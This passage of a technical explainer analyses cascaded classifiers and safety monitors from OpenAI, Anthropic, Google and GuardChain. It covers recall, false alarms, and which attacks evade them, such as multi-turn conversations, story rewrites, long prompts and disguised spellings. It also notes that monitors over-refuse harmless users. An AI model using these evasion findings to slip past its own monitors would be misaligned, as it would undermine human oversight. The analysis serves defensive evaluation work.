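| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–1 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. For a cascade with a threshold of 0.8, the bottom row matters most. An operator who trusted the scores would expect 25 of the 500 accepted answers to be wrong, but 100 are.

An evaluation needs both ECE and AUROC, because a score can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which answers to escalate. The model in the table is right on 595 of the 1,000 questions, so giving every answer a score of 0.595 would produce an ECE of zero. The AUROC would be 0.5, because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

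### Correcting calibration

**Temperature scaling** is the simplest correction. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each option a raw score called a logit, and temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, *T*. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top option has a probability of 84%. Dividing by a *T* of 2 makes them 2, 1 and 0.5, and that probability falls to 63%. The engineer chooses the *T* that makes the correct answers in a held-out set as probable as possible. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

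Temperature scaling doesn't change which option ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. That paper also cites evidence that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, so an operator should fit the temperature *T* on recent traffic and check it again when the traffic changes.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, engineers often use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers instead of one. It normally keeps the scores in the same order, so a cascade that escalates the lowest 30% of scores will still escalate the same requests. The operator can now read the threshold as an error rate.

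In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (January 2026) also use calibrated scores to compare two models and estimate where the large one helps. They run both models on a validation set and sort the questions into bins by the small model's confidence. The "confidence advantage" in each bin is the large model's average confidence minus the small model's. The cascade then runs the small model first and passes a question to the large model only if the small model's confidence falls in a bin where the advantage is large.

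Suppose the small model averages 0.2 in the lowest-confidence bin, 0.5 in the middle one and 0.9 in the highest, while the large model averages 0.3, 0.85 and 0.95. The large model's advantages are then 0.1, 0.35 and 0.05, so a cascade that can escalate only one bin escalates the middle one, whereas a plain confidence threshold would escalate the lowest.

Calibration reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.183 to 0.090 on questions that Hao and colleagues had not used for fitting. The model's confidence was still off by 9 percentage points on average. For another model, used for image classification, ECE fell from 0.262 to 0.030. Hao and colleagues report that their cascades lost almost no accuracy, but the fitting and test questions came from the same datasets, so these results don't show how well the method works under a distribution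 shift. The method also treats all questions in a bin alike, even if the large model can answer some and not others.

### Who loses when one threshold serves everyone

In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (October 2026), Hossen, Rahman and colleagues tested confidence routing across tasks and languages. They used three model families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), each with a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one of 3 to 4 billion. The questions were multiple-choice, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, and the cascade sent the questions with the lowest scores to the larger model first. The study compared 21,144 pairs of small-model and large-model answers.

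The score worked on two of the three tasks, with a mean AUROC for finding correctable errors of 0.705 in topic classification and 0.612 in reading comprehension. With half of all requests escalated, accuracy was 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points higher than with random escalation. Small models' answer probabilities can therefore carry information, contrary to what Mudgal's results suggest.

On the third task, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the AUROC was 0.510. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, 63% to 86% were wrong, depending on the model. Part of the problem was that both models failed on about two-thirds of the questions. But a perfect choice of which half to escalate would still have given an accuracy of 33% to 36%, while using the confidence score to choose gave 20% to 25%.

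Hossen and colleagues also found that a single ranking for all four languages sent uneven shares of their questions to the large model. In the worst case, the escalation rates of two languages differed by 30 percentage points. On average, the cascade escalated 44% of English questions and 53% of Bangla ones, but Bangla had the lowest escalation rate in three of the nine combinations of task and model family, and Urdu had the lowest in one. Compared with giving every language the same quota, the single ranking lowered accuracy in English by 1.35 points and raised it in the other languages by 0.26 to 0.56. English still had the highest accuracy, at 61%, compared with 48% for Urdu.

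Equal quotas removed the gap in escalation and made no statistically clear difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations. They didn't consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages, so an operator concerned about that gap would need to measure it separately. The tests used small models on multiple-choice questions, and larger models writing free text may behave differently.

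### Confidence in an answer and probability of harm

Like FrugalGPT's scorer, all these signals estimate whether an answer is correct, not whether it is dangerous, and calibration doesn't change that. Hao and colleagues define calibration as matching a score to the verdicts of a "verifier", which checks whether each answer is correct. A model may assign 98% confidence to a correct answer about how a toxin works, and that score is the same whether the user is a nurse or a poisoner.

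Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the small model's confidence is above the threshold on 700 requests, including 7 of the harmful ones. The small model handles those 7 and the large model receives the other 3. If the operator raises the threshold so that the small model keeps 400 requests, it might handle 4 of the harmful ones and pass the other 6 to the large model. All 10 still get an answer unless one of the models refuses.

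Stopping harmful requests and answers requires a second score that estimates the probability of harm. This score needs its own threshold and its own training examples, labelled for harm by people or by a trusted classifier. If 1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that gives every request a 1% probability of harm has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the operator also has to measure recall and the false positive rate.

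## Screening requests by subject with a small classifier

The first stage of a safety cascade can be a subject filter, like ChatGPT agent's, which escalates everything on a topic such as biology, harmless or not. The design in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead uses a misuse filter, which escalates only exchanges that look like attempts to get dangerous help.

A subject filter should always escalate the question about bird flu strains, because it concerns virology. A misuse filter might let it through, since a student could well ask the same question. A small model can easily recognise biology, but filtering by subject sends every harmless biology question to the second stage. A misuse filter can reduce that load, but it gives the small model part of the hardest judgement in the system.

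### How OpenAI's monitor sorts biology content

OpenAI monitors all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, scanning the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer at several points in each turn. A fast topical classifier checks whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers) places the response in a threat taxonomy, for which OpenAI names three main categories. The category determines whether the user may see the response.

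| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with bioweapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use |
| High-risk dual use | Help that makes it meaningfully easier to design, modify, spread, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work |

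A textbook account of why one bird flu strain spreads between mammals would be low-risk. Working instructions for modifying a strain would be high-risk even if a vaccine researcher asked for them, because the categories describe the help given, regardless of who asks.

The two tiers back up the agent's own training. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. On prompts that testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote to elicit forbidden content, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time without the monitors, which left the other 12.1% for the monitors to handle.

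### Setting a threshold by recall

OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold so that the classifier would catch at least 95% of biology-related content. To find such a threshold, an engineer scores a set of labelled examples and sorts the biology ones by score. With 1,000 biology examples, the threshold is the 950th-highest score. This method sets a minimum for recall but not for precision.

OpenAI measured a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 on examples that represent its production traffic. At those rates, 4 of every 100 biology items never reach the reasoning monitor, and roughly 26 of every 100 items that do reach it aren't about biology.

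Suppose that 2% of a million exchanges concern biology. The classifier catches 19,200 of these 20,000 and, at that precision, also escalates about 6,850 others. The reasoning monitor therefore reads about 26,000 exchanges, or 2.6% of the traffic. The 6,850 false alarms use extra compute, but the topical classifier alone doesn't block any answers.

The recall of 0.960 is the share of biology requests the classifier caught, not the share of harmful ones. The missed 4% could be mostly borderline topics such as nutrition, which would matter little, but could also include requests from people who hid what they were asking about. A test set that resembles ordinary traffic contains few such requests, so an operator can't assume that the classifier would catch 96% of them. The labels were also synthetic, so the recall figure is only as reliable as the process that produced them.

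The reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, so it missed about 16% of the content it should have stopped, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example. On ordinary traffic, recall would probably be higher because more of the cases are clear. Precision could be higher or lower, because the cases are easier but harmful requests are much rarer. Because OpenAI tested the classifier and the monitor on different examples, multiplying their recalls doesn't give a measured recall for the whole system.

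When the monitor raises a false alarm, the user doesn't get an answer. OpenAI acknowledged that it had favored recall over precision and that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

In August 2025, OpenAI placed the same classifier and monitor in front of two GPT-5 reasoning models and repeated the old figures without testing again. Reusing the figures is reasonable for the topical classifier, since a conversation about biology looks much the same whichever model takes part. It is less convincing for the monitor, which judges responses that a new model may write differently. Some newer evidence came from nineteen red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) with doctorates in biology, who spent about 380 hours on GPT-5 and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three of the reports contained specific and practically useful information, and OpenAI says the monitor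 would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found one jailbreak that got past every layer.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI kept the two tiers through 2026 but extended them to a second subject, tightened what the second tier blocks, and added classifiers to the first. In March, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described a topical classifier for cybersecurity, followed by a reasoning monitor with its own taxonomy. The low-risk category covers legitimate and educational work that someone could misuse. The high-risk category includes complex exploitation techniques and searches for software vulnerabilities by AI agents. A third category covers harmful actions against other people's systems.

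In April, with GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the cybersecurity monitor to also block some advanced dual-use help, such as large-scale vulnerability research by agents, for users outside its program for vetted security workers. The topical classifier, which forms the first stage, still only had to recognise cybersecurity. A practical advantage of subject filters is that an operator can change what the second stage blocks without retraining the first.

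The first tier changed in July, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced activation classifiers, which read the guarded model's internal activations as a probe does. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, these run alongside an updated version of the older topical classifiers, and content escalates if any classifier flags it. Luna, the smallest and cheapest model, has only topical classifiers.

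Escalating a request when any classifier flags it raises recall, and the gain is larger when the classifiers miss different things. If two classifiers each miss 5% of biology content and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% gets past both. If they miss the same content, 5% still gets through. The false alarm rate also rises, by an amount that depends on how much the classifiers' false alarms overlap. Activation classifiers also add work to each release, because activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI has to train and tune a separate set of classifiers for each one.

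OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to look for signs that a model is about to write something harmful. When they find such signs, the system pauses the text on the user's screen during a separate check, then resumes or blocks the answer. OpenAI reserves this misuse filter for higher-risk uses, so its safeguards have combined both approaches since GPT-5.6.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured the recall of the system from end to end, which it had not done for ChatGPT agent.

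| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated text | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

Overall recall is presumably higher than recall on prompts or generated text alone because a flag on either counts. If misses on the two were independent, overall recall would be 1 − 0.123 × 0.103 = 98.7% for biology and 1 − 0.251 × 0.202 = 94.9% for cybersecurity. The measured values are well below that, which suggests that the classifier is more likely to miss the generated text when it has missed the prompt. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as generated text seems to have added less than one percentage point to recall.

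The examples were again deliberately difficult, and the published figures cover only recall, so they don't show how many harmless users the system turned away. OpenAI said that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but could also hinder harmless users. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks (methods that work across many forbidden requests) for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours. The institute had more access than a real attacker would, including to the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI worked to block these methods, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

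OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it also made Astra's safeguards better at taking earlier conversations into account. In a test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, Astra with safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. The test counted the models' own refusals along with blocks by the monitors, so the monitors may account for only part of the difference.

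### Reading the request and the reply together

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks got past both, because a reply can look harmless on its own but dangerous alongside the request that prompted it. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then scores the reply in small batches as the model writes it, taking the request into account each time. The system can therefore stop an answer partway through. It stores its computations for earlier text so it doesn't have to process the whole exchange again for each batch.

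The existing request classifier worked well on whole exchanges without special training. But it was based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the one that had been checking replies, so the new arrangement used 50% more compute than the old pair.

To test it, Anthropic offered red-teamers maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a method that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old pair over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to develop.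 Red-teamers found one method that did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to develop.

### Why the first stage can be weaker

In Anthropic's cascade, a flag from the small classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage. Suppose an operator is willing to refuse at most 0.1% of traffic. A small classifier set to flag that share might catch 60% of attacks. With a lower threshold, it might flag 10% of traffic and catch 97%. If the classifier worked alone, all of that 10% would be refused. In a cascade, the second stage clears most of the flagged requests, so the operator can use the lower threshold.

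The small classifier's task is also easier in a cascade, because it only has to rank nearly all attacks among the most suspicious 10% of exchanges. A classifier working alone would have to rank them among the top 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from their own earlier red-teaming, and this threshold produced the 10% escalation rate. Their second stage was a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

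The first stage's 77% share of the cost follows from the relative prices of the two stages and the escalation rate. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the first costs a third of that, or 0.333. Escalating 10% of exchanges adds 0.1, for a total of 0.433, and 0.333/0.433 = 77%. By this calculation, the cascade costs 57% less than running the second stage on every exchange.

The other published figures imply a smaller saving. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage classifier running alone on all traffic would already have used 3 times less than the original. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, whereas 1/0.433 gives 2.3. Rounding could explain some of the difference. The escalated exchanges may also have been longer than average. If so, the first stage's true share of the compute was below 77%.

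Either way, the cheap classifier accounts for most of the cost, so an engineer who wants to reduce spending should start there. Halving the classifier's price would save 38%, while halving the escalation rate to 5% would lower the total from 0.433 to 0.383, a saving of 12%.

Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the lower-compute system, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the 5 got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

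### How the probe works

A probe makes the first stage almost free, because it uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z* = *W* · *ψ* + *b*

Here *ψ* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The score *z* is a logit, which a standard formula converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%.

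In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to score text as the model writes it is difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two exchanges open with the same chemistry homework and only one later turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. This is because half of the exchanges that begin this way are harmful. Yet the opening is harmless, and an operator wouldn't want to interrupt it.

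Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight in training to tokens with high scores. The weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score, so a token with a score of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can then give the homework a low score with almost no penalty. Training heavily penalises a high score in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate when a single flag can stop the rest of an answer.

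They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Each change alone made the probe better at stopping attacks, and using both worked best.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small external classifier from the first stage of the earlier cascade and only slightly more than the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless science questions than either classifier, which would be a serious fault if it worked alone but matters less when a second stage checks what it flags.

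The two external classifiers also shared more mistakes with each other than with the probe. One likely reason is that the probe reads the guarded model's internal state, while the classifiers read only the text. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the two external classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the best weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

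### Combining the two scores

The final system, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier scores the exchange too. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system stops an answer when the final score is above 0 (an invented threshold). The probe gives an exchange a score of 2, so the exchange goes to the classifier. If the classifier's score is −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier's score is −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65 and the system stops the answer, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. With this probe score, the answer continues only if the classifier's score is below about −2.4.

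The probe therefore both selects which exchanges to escalate and contributes more than half of the final score. A high probe score never stops an answer by itself, unlike in Google's cascade for Gemini. But a low score still lets an exchange through without a second check.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a new system runs alongside the existing one without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the second check cleared about 99% of those, leaving 0.05% of all exchanges flagged for refusal.

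### Comparing Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues measured compute relative to the old pair of classifiers, and security by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries.

| System | Relative compute | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
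| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the production-grade system used about 8 times less compute than the two-stage cascade and over 40 times less than the exchange classifier.

The evidence on security is weaker, even though red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that answered all eight questions. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities, so the apparent improvement over that system is less than one vulnerability. The old pair's rate would have produced 3.7, a more meaningful difference but still a small number. Between campaigns,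 Anthropic also changed the Claude models it tested the systems on and how it paid red-teamers, and it replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

The production-grade system refused slightly more requests than the two systems before it. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.38%, the rate Anthropic reported for its first such system in 2025. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%, and the reduction from that rate is about a third. Some of the refused requests were presumably real attacks, so the share of harmless requests it refused should be below 0.05%.

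### Choosing between a subject filter and a misuse filter

The choice depends first on how much of an operator's traffic falls within the subject. A biology filter saves a general chatbot a lot of compute, because most users ask about other things. At a biotechnology company, it would escalate nearly everything. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and 70% of requests concern biology, the cascade uses 0.333 + 0.7 = 1.033 times as much compute as sending every exchange straight to the second stage. Such a company would have to use a misuse filter or drop the first stage.

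Some subjects also have less clear boundaries than others. Cybersecurity overlaps with ordinary programming, so a filter with high recall will probably escalate a lot of routine software work. A misuse filter avoids some of these escalations, but the operator may have to retrain it whenever the definition of misuse changes, and may need new examples as attackers change their methods.

The two approaches also tend to miss different requests. A subject filter fails when a user hides the topic, or when the danger lies in a subject the operator didn't include. A misuse filter may detect the attempt to hide something, especially if it resembles attacks in the training data. It is more likely to miss a dangerous question asked plainly, in the words a student or researcher would use, which a subject filter should escalate because of its topic.

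The published results don't show which approach catches more harm, because they use measures that can't be converted into each other. OpenAI reports recall on sets of difficult examples, and Cunningham and colleagues report how often paid attackers succeeded. An operator who can run both filters can escalate any request that either one flags, and compare what each misses on the same labelled traffic.

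## How much harmful content a weak first stage misses

The second stage of a screening cascade only checks requests that the first stage flags, so the system's recall can't exceed the first stage's. If the first stage catches 60% of harmful requests, the system catches at most 60%, even with a perfect second stage.

These misses are also hard to notice. An operator can review the requests the first stage flagged, but the ones it missed are mixed in with far more harmless requests.

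### Combining the recall of two stages

Suppose that, tested on the same set of harmful requests, the first stage catches 96.0% and the second catches 83.8%. The cascade stops a request only if both stages flag it, so its recall depends on how much their misses overlap.

At best, the second stage would also have missed everything that the first stage misses. The first stage then does no extra damage, and the cascade's recall is 0.838. At worst, the two stages miss entirely different requests. Their miss rates of 4.0% and 16.2% then add up to 20.2%, which leaves a recall of 0.798. For any two recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ that add up to at least 1,

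*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1 ≤ joint recall ≤ the smaller of *r*₁ and *r*₂

If the stages err independently, the joint recall is the product of their recalls, 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804. The gap between the bounds always equals the better stage's miss rate, here 4 percentage points, so how much their errors overlap matters little when one stage misses very little.

The figures 0.960 and 0.838 are the recalls OpenAI published for the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor, the two tiers of ChatGPT agent's biology monitor. Because OpenAI measured them on different examples, neither the product nor the bounds apply to that system. The topical classifier might do better or worse on the harder examples used to test the reasoning monitor. The system's recall on those examples would be 0.838 if the classifier recognised all of them, but between 0.638 and 0.800 if it recognised only 80%.

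An engineer can avoid this problem by measuring the second stage's recall only on the harmful requests that the first stage escalates. Multiplying that figure by the first stage's recall gives the cascade's exact recall, whether or not the two stages' errors are independent.

### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage has a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 5%. The second has a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 1% on the requests it receives.

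The first stage escalates 96 of the 100 harmful requests and misses 4. The second stage catches about 81 of those 96 and misses about 15. Of the 999,900 harmless requests, the first stage escalates 49,995, and the second blocks about 500 of those. The second stage receives about 5% of the traffic, and the system blocks about six harmless requests for each harmful one.

The next table varies the first stage's recall and keeps everything else the same.

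| First-stage recall | Lost at first stage | Lost at second stage | Caught | Caught if the second stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 16 | 83 | 99 |
| 96% | 4 | 15 | 81 | 96 |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| 60% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

When the first stage has 96% recall, most of the misses happen at the second stage, so an engineer should look for improvements there. Raising the second stage's recall from 84% to 90% would catch about 6 more harmful requests per 100, while raising the first stage's from 96% to 99% would catch between 2 and 3 more. When the first stage has only 60% recall, it misses four times as many harmful requests as the second stage, and a better second stage can do little about those misses.

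The figure of 500 blocked requests assumes that the second stage's 1% false positive rate holds on escalated requests. The rate may well be higher there, because the first stage has already flagged these harmless requests as suspicious and the second may misclassify them too. If the 1% was measured on ordinary traffic, the second stage would wrongly flag 9,999 harmless requests when run on everything. In the worst case, all 9,999 would be among the 49,995 harmless requests that escalate, and the cascade would block them all. An operator therefore has to measure both the second stage's recall and its false positive rate on escalated requests.

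### Clear, ask or block

The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, which gives miss rates for several kinds of attack, uses a cascade in which a probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a larger language model. The larger model's recall no longer limits the system's, because the probe can block attacks that the larger model would have cleared. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, the probe clears 5, blocks 60 and sends 35 to the larger model, which catches 28 of them. The system catches 88, even if the larger model alone would have caught only 84. The system still misses the 5 attacks that the probe cleared, and the larger model can no longer correct the probe's false alarms above the upper threshold.

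To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a policy that sends every validation example to the larger model. They then reassign the examples with the lowest and highest scores to the probe, at each step choosing the end that adds the least error per call avoided. The error sometimes falls because the probe correctly classifies some examples that the larger model gets wrong.

An operator with a fixed budget could also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds, which would put the average cost between the costs of the two pairs. Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by resubmitting a request until they get a favorable result. The setting with the lowest error doesn't require random switching.

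### What the Gemini probes missed

The study covered requests for help with cyber-attacks, and the classifiers judged only the user's input. The researchers trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, which included 41 multi-turn attacks and no long prompts. They then tested the probes on data that deliberately differed from the training data. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories and could run to about a million tokens. The multi-turn attacks began as harmless conversations and later became malicious. For another test, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite attacks as stories.

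The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed. Flash Lite, Flash and Pro are Gemini 2.5 models of increasing capability, all given the same instructions for detecting misuse.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long prompts | Many turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
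| Probe chosen for the cascade | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The averaging probe scores every token and takes the mean, so a short malicious request barely changes the score when it sits among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but this wasn't enough on long prompts either. The probe the researchers chose for the cascade calculates a weighted average for each stretch of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, so a harmful passage scores about the same however much text surrounds it.

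Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many parts that could score high by accident. One variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the chosen probe. A standard attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

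The better design helped much less with attacks spread over many turns or rewritten as stories. The chosen probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the story attacks, about twice as many as Flash. A second stage could catch some of these, but only those that score above the lower threshold. The rates in the table come from classifiers with a single threshold, so they don't show how many missed attacks a cascade would have escalated.

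Pro missed more attacks of every kind than Flash, although it is the more capable model. It also raised fewer false alarms in all four tests on harmless requests, so it may simply have required stronger evidence to flag an attack. Flash Lite was no better than the probe on most kinds of attack and far worse on long prompts, so it would have made a poor second stage for them.

### Did the cascade beat the larger model?

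Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 2.64% for their chosen probe, 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Pro and 3.71% for Flash Lite. Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash increased the error. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every budget, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

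The size of the advantage is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap at most settings, largely because a probe's performance depends on the random values it starts training with. The researchers trained each probe from 100 different starting points and kept the one that did best in validation, and another 100 might have produced a better or worse probe. The results are good evidence that the cascade performs about as well as Flash at a small fraction of the cost, but weak evidence that it performs better.

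The paper also claims that the cascade has a lower false negative rate than the larger model alone while sending that model fewer than 10% of requests. But the chart it cites shows weighted error, which can fall when there are fewer false alarms even if the system misses more attacks. The share of requests sent to Flash is also unclear, since it is 8% in the main results and about 3% in an appendix.

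The system is still vulnerable to a determined attacker. In a separate test, an attacking model tried to disguise harmful requests, and an attempt succeeded only if it got past the monitor and drew a harmful answer from Gemini. After the attacker's instructions were automatically tuned, 26% of single attempts succeeded. Google has nonetheless used the study's findings to deploy probes in Gemini, where they make monitoring much cheaper.

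### When the first stage is confidently wrong

An operator can reduce first-stage misses by widening the band of scores that triggers escalation, but only if the missed attacks score near the middle. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a first stage whose missed attacks often didn't score near the middle.

The GuardChain cascade starts with a keyword filter, then uses a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), and finally Mamba-130M, a 130-million-parameter language model that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The classifier scores each prompt from 0 to 1, based mainly on how often certain words and word fragments occur. With the default margin of 0.15 on either side of 0.5, the system blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and escalates the rest to Mamba-130M.

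LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, did as well as the more expensive Mamba on attacks from the same collections as the training data. LightGBM had a recall of 95.9% at an estimated cost of $2.77 per million requests, compared with 95.6% at $6.80 for Mamba. A support vector machine (SVM), an even simpler classifier, cost 17 cents per million requests. In a cascade with the default margin, it escalated fewer than 8% of prompts, and the miss rate stayed below 4%.

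The researchers then trained the CPU classifiers on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on 3,196 attacks from five others. The keyword filter and LightGBM together caught 889 of these, or 28%. Escalating uncertain prompts to Mamba caught another 397, which raised recall to 40%. Most of the 1,910 missed attacks used words that were rare or absent in the CPU classifier's training data. Such words have almost no effect on its score, so it gave many unfamiliar attacks a low score instead of an uncertain one.

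Mamba alone caught 97.5% of these attacks, but it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, compared with 7 for the cascade. Mamba may also have had an unfair advantage from training on attacks much like those in the test. Majhi and colleagues report results for the same trained Mamba model in all their main tests, and the training data for the first test included all nine collections.

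In the paper, LightGBM also scored an F1 of 0.412 on the five collections after training on the other four, but 0.991 in an experiment where its training data covered all nine. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Because 97% of the test prompts were attacks, flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985, only slightly less than 0.991. Still, LightGBM must have caught nearly all of the attacks to reach that score. Much of the original failure therefore came from the classifier's training data, and its size does not fully explain the failure.

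### Paying for fewer misses

Majhi and colleagues also tested different margins on prompts disguised with swapped letters, misspellings and invisible characters. The miss rates in this table are calculated from the precision and F1 they reported.

| Margin on each side of 0.5 | LightGBM first: escalated | LightGBM first: missed | SVM first: escalated | SVM first: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 79% | 6.1% | 66% |
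| 0.15 | 11.3% | 72% | 19.3% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 65% | 35.9% | 42% |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 51% | 54.6% | 26% |

With the SVM as the first stage, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.35 cuts the miss rate from 66% to 26%. At the prices above, this raises the cost per million requests from about $0.58 to $3.88, still less than the $6.80 for running Mamba on every request. The SVM cascade misses fewer attacks than the LightGBM cascade at every margin, partly because the SVM is uncertain more often and so escalates more requests.

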